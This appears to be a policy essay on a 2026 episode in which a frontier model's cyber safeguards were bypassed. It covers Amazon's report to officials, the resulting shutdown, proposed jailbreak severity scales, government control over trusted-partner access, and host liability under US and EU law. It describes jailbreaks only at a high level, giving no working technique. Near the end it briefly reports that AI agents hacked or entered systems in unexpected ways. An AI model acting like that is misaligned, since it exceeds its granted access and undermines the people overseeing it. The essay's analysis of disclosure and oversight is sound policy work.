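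The UK government's AI Security Institute had already found weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The institute got past the safeguards in single exchanges within hours, and within days it had extended the method to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In April it had taken only six hours to find a universal bypass for GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, yet the US government left that model on the market. Officials appear to have treated a narrow bypass of Fable far more harshly than a broad bypass of GPT-5.5, though one possible defence is that Fable's underlying model is more capable, so a bypass could expose more dangerous capabilities.

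Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted this kind of trade-off. On the public evidence, the bypass was probably minor, and closing it has inconvenienced ordinary programmers.

### Two readings of Amazon's conduct

The generous reading is that Amazon, a capable partner, found a weakness and warned the authorities. Amazon went to Anthropic first. Jassy raised the matter during a call about something else, which would be an unusual way to start a campaign against a competitor, and he spoke about every developer's models. Amazon also stood to lose a lot of money if Anthropic's value fell. At November's prices, a 10% fall would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by $13.5 billion to $15 billion, more than it has invested so far. Fortune (2026)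 reported that Anthropic had accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter.

The suspicious reading is that Amazon, a partner with commercial interests, bypassed orderly disclosure. Jassy spoke to Bessent at most two days after Fable's release, which left Anthropic almost no time to respond. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about the hostility between Anthropic and the administration, but find it unclear whether he expected export controls. Amazon also had its own models to sell and a large investment in OpenAI, which was competing with Anthropic to go public first.

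Gizmodo compared Amazon's investment in Anthropic with Amazon's total market value. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* calculated that the stake was about 5% of that value in November, so Amazon could have survived a loss. That doesn't give Amazon a reason to want one, and none of these reports contains evidence that it meant to hurt Anthropic. AWS did not agree to offer OpenAI's cyber models until December, six months after the shutdown, and it still sells Mythos too, though the agreement may look suspicious in hindsight.

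Two days is far less than the 90 days Anthropic has usually allowed for ordinary software flaws. A developer needs less time to fix a bypass of a hosted model, because it can add a safeguard on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. A few days or a week would have been reasonable unless attackers were already using the bypass, and nobody has reported that they were.

Both readings may give Amazon too much importance. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials were already angry that Anthropic had given Mythos to more organisations than they had approved. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, though Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the bypass. Jassy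 was not the only technology executive in contact with officials, according to reports summarised by GeekWire, and CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also bypassed Fable's safeguards. The most likely explanation is that an ordinary warning reached officials who were already inclined to act.

Amazon could clear up much of this by publishing when it told Anthropic, what it asked officials to do, and whether it had run the same tests on other models, including its own. The last would be the most revealing, because Anthropic's results suggest that GPT-5.5 would have produced the same output. If Amazon knew that on 11 June, it should have told Bessent. Officials got a misleading picture if Amazon had tested only Fable, even if everyone at Amazon acted in good faith.

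Amazon's investment also gave it a reason to say nothing. A provider that owns a large part of a developer might be tempted to keep quiet about a dangerous bypass it found just before the developer sold shares to the public. For everyone else, that would be worse than an exaggerated warning. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking the company had "snitched". If partners start to see reporting as snitching, developers and governments will hear about fewer bypasses.

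### What the case has to do with restricted access

Amazon did not need special access to find the bypass, because Fable 5 was on general release and a researcher with an ordinary account could have run the same tests. Excluding AWS from Glasswing would not have prevented the shutdown.

Amazon's position gave its warning more weight. The administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner", and Amazon could mention a finding to the White House and speak to the Treasury secretary the same day, which very few researchers can do. The case therefore helps show how a partner may handle sensitive findings, but it is weak evidence about whether a cloud provider should have access to Mythos.

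The order also covered Mythos 5, the restricted version, although its users already had permission to do much of what Fable's safeguards blocked and so gained nothing from bypassing them. Approved defenders lost access to it for at least two weeks because of a problem in the public version. A developer that offers both versions of a model has to expect that a problem with one can cut off access to the other.

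### Scoring the severity of a bypass

When it restored Fable, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating bypasses, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the model for it was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The proposal has four criteria:

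| Criterion | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on one narrow target | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
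| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain it? | It takes specialist knowledge to find | It is already public |

In a July draft, Anthropic combined the four scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) rating, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0. Reviewers may raise a rating if they think the formula doesn't account for something, but may not lower it.

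Anthropic illustrates the capability criterion with the Log4j flaw of 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards that December and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the rating would have been high, because attackers would have gained a new capability. If someone did the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

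If the scale had been applied to the events of June, Anthropic and Sacks would have disagreed sharply over the bypass's score. According to Anthropic's results, the bypass added no capability, so it would rate CJS-0 no matter how easily people could find it. Sacks's description implies a high score. The scale wouldn't have ended the argument, but it would have reduced much of it to whether other available models can do the same thing, which testers can check fairly quickly. Anthropic had its first answer to that question on the evening of the order.

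The rule about zero also gives whoever runs the comparison a lot of power. A developer wants a low score and could choose easy examples, while a rival could choose the few on which the model does unusually well, so neither should set the capability score alone.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a similar scale in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the scale uses four criteria much like Anthropic's, scores each from zero to three, and groups them into severity and likelihood. The capability gain score limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. Nearly six months after the shutdown, the scale is still a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

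CNAS proposed different criteria, including whether a bypass lasts through a long task or works only in a single exchange. More importantly, it suggested that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive each report, reproduce the bypass, try it on models from across the industry and judge the risk. Neither the developer nor its competitors would then make the comparison, though one of the two judges would be the agency that had wanted controls on Anthropic before Fable's launch.

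### Whether an agreed reporting route would have changed the outcome

If such a route had existed in June, Amazon could have sent its report to Anthropic and CAISI at the same time. CAISI would have tested the bypass on Fable and several other models, asked Anthropic to respond, and given Bessent a rating within days. If CAISI's results had matched Anthropic's, the rating would have been low, and Anthropic could have trained its new classifier while Fable stayed online.

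But the Commerce Department already had CAISI's experts on its staff, and it issued the order the day after Jassy's call. Officials determined to act could have ignored a low rating just as easily. Both sides later agreed that the government lacked clear tools for assessing such incidents, according to a Politico report relayed by Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*. This suggests at least some of the trouble came from confusion, which a reporting route could have reduced. Such a route would probably have made the shutdown less likely and almost certainly slower and easier to challenge.

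An agreed procedure that set whom to tell and when would have done more to settle the doubts about Amazon. A company that follows one doesn't have to make that choice itself, so its other interests matter less. Jassy had no such rule, and people can now read almost any motive into his decision.

Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber-related bypasses of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a bypass without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can also report it to other affected developers, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and has promised to notify the government of significant bypasses itself. Most developers still exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes.

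Cloud providers still need a rule for when they may go to officials directly. A workable rule would let a provider tell the developer and CAISI on the same day, and give the developer a fixed number of days to respond unless attackers are already using the bypass. The provider's report should list its investments in the developer and the developer's rivals, and give the results of the same test on the provider's own models.

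## Who chooses the partners and who answers for failures

When the US government let Mythos 5 return in June, it also decided who could use the model, a decision Anthropic had made itself two months earlier. Developers and officials have shared that decision ever since, on terms that aren't public. It is also unclear who would have to pay if they chose badly.

### Three ways to choose

A developer can pick its partners alone, pick them with the government, or admit any organisation that meets published criteria. The method matters most to organisations that are left out, such as a regional cloud company that hosts the records of 200 hospitals and wants early access to a new model.

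If Anthropic alone chooses the partners, it can decide quickly, and it can also monitor how they use the model and cut them off. But it can favour its investors and suppliers, and it doesn't owe the regional company an explanation if it rejects it, though that company can still ask OpenAI for access.

Officials should also have a say because they may know about threats that the developer missed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. But if the same officials advise both developers, a company they distrust has no other developer to turn to. It may never learn why it was refused, because the reasons could be secret or political.

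With published criteria, the regional company could see what it lacked, such as security staff on duty at night, then fix the problem and apply again. The Xen project used published criteria for its warning list. However, the developer would have more work, because it would have to assess every applicant, and a hostile applicant could tailor its application to the criteria. Officials also couldn't publish everything they know about a company's links to foreign spies.

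Anthropic's current programme mixes all three methods. It publishes its tiers, takes open applications and involves government in reviewing newcomers to the top tier. AWS, Google and Microsoft did not go through that review because they were already members.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The government's formal role comes from an order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers.

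A model that passes the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards.

Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

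- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to select the trusted partners, who get early access partly to make critical infrastructure more secure

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners. News reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer finished a model on 1 March and used the full period, AWS couldn't start using it to search its hypervisor until 31 March. The order doesn't set the length of the partners' head start, so the public might wait another week or a year.

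The order subjects the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but its clause on trusted partners has no such requirements. An NSA analyst testing a new version of Mythos would therefore work under safeguards the order requires, while an AWS engineer using the same model would be bound only by Anthropic's contract and whatever the framework adds. This omission is strange because the partners will probably have far more users than the government's testing team, and some partners sell competing models. A developer is free to impose conditions for each of a provider's roles, but the order doesn't require it to.

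Section 3 of the order doesn't define a trusted partner or mention cloud providers. Elsewhere, the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A rejected applicant can't use the order to challenge a decision in court, because it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

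Section 3 also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can do under that section. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 statute and a rule about foreign military intelligence, and treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

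Cloud providers have their own reason to worry about that legal theory. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, a company could need a licence for foreign employees who maintain AI infrastructure, even inside the United States. AWS, for example, could need government permission for foreign employees to maintain its own data centres.

### The lists of June 2026

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again. Semafor reported that his letter listed them in an attachment, Annex A, and let them share the model with their foreign employees. Other organisations still needed a licence. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

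The full list of partners is not public, as Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’* notes. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* cites a source who said it included many Fortune 500 companies. Anthropic described the group as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" in a statement quoted in Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5*. AWS, Google and Microsoft fit both descriptions, so at least one of them was probably on the list, but no report confirms this.

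The list had legal force for only four days, because the government lifted the controls on 30 June, but its influence lasted longer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos to a broader group.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on the day of Lutnick's letter. Accounts differ on who chose them. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The difference probably mattered little in practice. The government had just forced Anthropic's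 two best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat feedback as an instruction. Both Altman and the company said they didn't want the arrangement to become permanent.

AWS hosted the GPT-5.6 preview on Bedrock (The Next Web, *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners*, 2026), but its engineers may not have been able to use the model on AWS's own code.

| Selection | Who chose | Cloud providers included |
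|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | Anthropic | AWS, Google and Microsoft |
| Mythos 5 list, 26 June | Commerce Department, after talks with Anthropic | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | OpenAI, with government approval or feedback | AWS as host; users unknown |
| Trusted partners under the August framework | Developers and the government | Unknown |

### Who has controlled access since July

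On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration had taken over the choice of partners. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases. It also reported that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and said "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

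Both accounts could be literally true. A developer that asks officials about each partner and drops those they dislike has made its own decision, but the officials have controlled the result.

The framework might have settled the matter, but the White House hasn't published it. Officials said they had finished it by the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August they went through it with selected companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Microsoft attended. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) also names Google. Neither article names Amazon, though both mention other, unnamed companies. Attending the briefing doesn't show that a company has become a trusted partner.

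Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the government's 30 days, models have to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes this limit to include the developer's own staff. Nobody has reported similar rules for trusted partners afterwards. Axios' sources couldn't say who the partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify.

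Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, points out that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so the White House could publish it without declassifying anything. More than two dozen groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked it to do so in September in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts, but argue that a framework known only to the largest AI companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

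The letter had no immediate effect, as CBS News found the next day, and accounts of the administration's AI policy from October and December don't mention a release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership of the trusted partner programme may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

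The best evidence of continuing government influence comes from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this version was available only to a group of US organisations, and that the company was coordinating with the government to add domestic and foreign partners. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. The request did not cut the institute off completely, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release.

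By December, the government seems to have had real influence over who got the newest and most capable models first. There is much less evidence that it approves ordinary users. Individuals can apply for the lower tiers of both developers' programmes, and no report describes officials checking them one by one.

The secrecy goes further than security requires. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to look harmless on them, so it makes sense to keep the threshold classified. But the government could still publish what an organisation must do to become a trusted partner. Naming every partner might help attackers choose targets, though Anthropic named twelve in April and the Xen project names all of its members. A sensible compromise would be to publish the criteria, the number of partners in each industry, and the names of any that also host or sell the model.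 The developer would apply the criteria, officials could object on security grounds, and someone not involved in either decision would hear appeals.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of such models under civilian leadership. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan's readers that AI governance belongs where it "can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would find it harder than the NSA does to keep its reasons for choosing partners secret, though the bill would not by itself make the selection fairer.

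### One misuse and four parties

Suppose Anthropic approves a payments company in Ohio to use Mythos through Amazon Bedrock. One of the company's security testers uses the model to build an exploit and breaks into a hospital's records system. The hospital spends $20 million on recovery.

The tester has committed a crime, and the executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The payments company has almost certainly broken its agreements with AWS and Anthropic, which allow only authorised testing. Whether it owes the hospital money would depend on state law and how well it supervised the tester. A company that gave 300 employees access to Mythos and never checked its logs would be in a much worse position than one whose tester got around good controls.

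AWS keeps the Bedrock logs, so it is best placed to notice the misuse and preserve the evidence. It also has to carry out any decision to cut the customer off. If an automated alert sat unread at AWS for a week while the tester worked, the hospital's lawyers would argue that AWS had been negligent. They might lose, because the hospital has no contract with AWS for this service, and it isn't settled whether a host owes a duty of care to strangers harmed by another company's model.

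Anthropic approved the tester, so it should be able to show what it checked, how quickly it acted once it knew of the crime, and whether it warned the hospital and OpenAI, which might have approved the same tester. The hospital could claim that Anthropic vetted the payments company carelessly, or that the model was a defective product. A court would have to decide whether the tester's crime broke the link between Anthropic's conduct and the harm.

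The government would be the hardest to hold to account. If officials had helped to approve the payments company, they would share moral responsibility for the failure. But the executive order gives the hospital no claim against them, and US law generally protects officials' policy judgements from claims for damages. Joint selection makes this worse, because Anthropic could cite the government's review while the government could reply that Anthropic made the final decision. A written record of who recommended what would at least let an investigator establish what part each played.

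Cloud contracts commonly cap the provider's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the payments company paid the hospital the full $20 million and then tried to recover it from AWS under a $400,000 cap, it would get back at most 2%. The terms between AWS and Anthropic for such an event are not public.

### Whether AI laws reach the host

New laws on advanced AI mostly apply to the company that trained the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AWS does not become the developer of Mythos by running it for customers.

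California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" involving its models to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The hospital break-in probably wouldn't qualify. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, but it means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts towards it only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. A person directed the hospital attack, and the damage was $20 million. SB 53 may therefore not require anyone to report a serious misuse of a restricted model.

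New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and place their main duties on large frontier developers. New York will give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Under the EU AI Act, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. For the most capable general-purpose models, the provider must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. If AWS runs the servers for an Anthropic model, Anthropic still answers to the European Commission for their security. AWS would take on these duties only for a model it sold as its own or had heavily modified.

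The Act's definition of a serious incident is also broader than California's. It includes serious harm to one person's health and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the hospital were in Germany and a patient was seriously harmed because doctors couldn't open the patient's records, Anthropic might well have to report it, provided the model was on the EU market.

| Law | Main duties | Does it reach AWS as host of Mythos? |
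|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model and its infrastructure | Not directly, but Anthropic must make sure the servers are secure |

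The same laws can also apply to Amazon, Google and Microsoft as developers of Nova, Gemini and MAI, if those models are large enough. But a safety framework that Google writes for Gemini doesn't have to cover Claude on Google Cloud.

Other rules do apply to hosts, including European and British oversight of critical suppliers to banks. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes data centres check who owns and controls their customers, but it would not constrain an American tester.

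The gap matters most when the host discovers a problem first. Suppose someone steals the Mythos weights from AWS's machines and uses them in an attack that kills a patient. If AWS confirms this on day 0 but doesn't tell Anthropic until day 10, the California deadline could fall on day 25 and the New York one on day 13, because both depend on what the developer knows. A contract could prevent most of this delay by requiring AWS to notify Anthropic within 24 hours.

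### The White House Accord

The administration has also asked companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September, technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the audits and enforces repairs. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

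At a meeting with officials on 3 December, signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the companies at the meeting as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. Neither account names them as signatories, so there is no evidence that either has accepted the audit commitments, though they might have signed in September and missed the meeting. Of the three large cloud providers, only Google has clearly accepted them. Its commitments may not cover its hosting of other companies' models, since the reported terms don't specify whether "deployment" includes that.

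Anthropic's auditor is supposed to check that the systems for detecting trouble work. For Bedrock, the auditor would have to examine AWS's work or leave out an important part of the system. AWS doesn't have to give the auditor access unless its contract with Anthropic requires it.

The Accord also seems to be aimed at models that misbehave on their own. The reported controls are meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unexpected ways, after several incidents in which AI agents did so. But the tester in Ohio asked Mythos for an exploit and got one, so the model was doing what it was meant to do. Auditors could find that every control worked as intended and still miss this kind of misuse.

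Existing law may yet fill some of these gaps. Baker Botts reports that a White House task force is considering how liability laws could apply to AI companies, and that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several of them. Neither had produced a rule for hosts when that report came out in October. Until one exists, a developer that wants a cloud provider to answer for its part in a failure has to write that into the hosting contract, with reporting deadlines, auditor access, and a liability cap high enough to matter.
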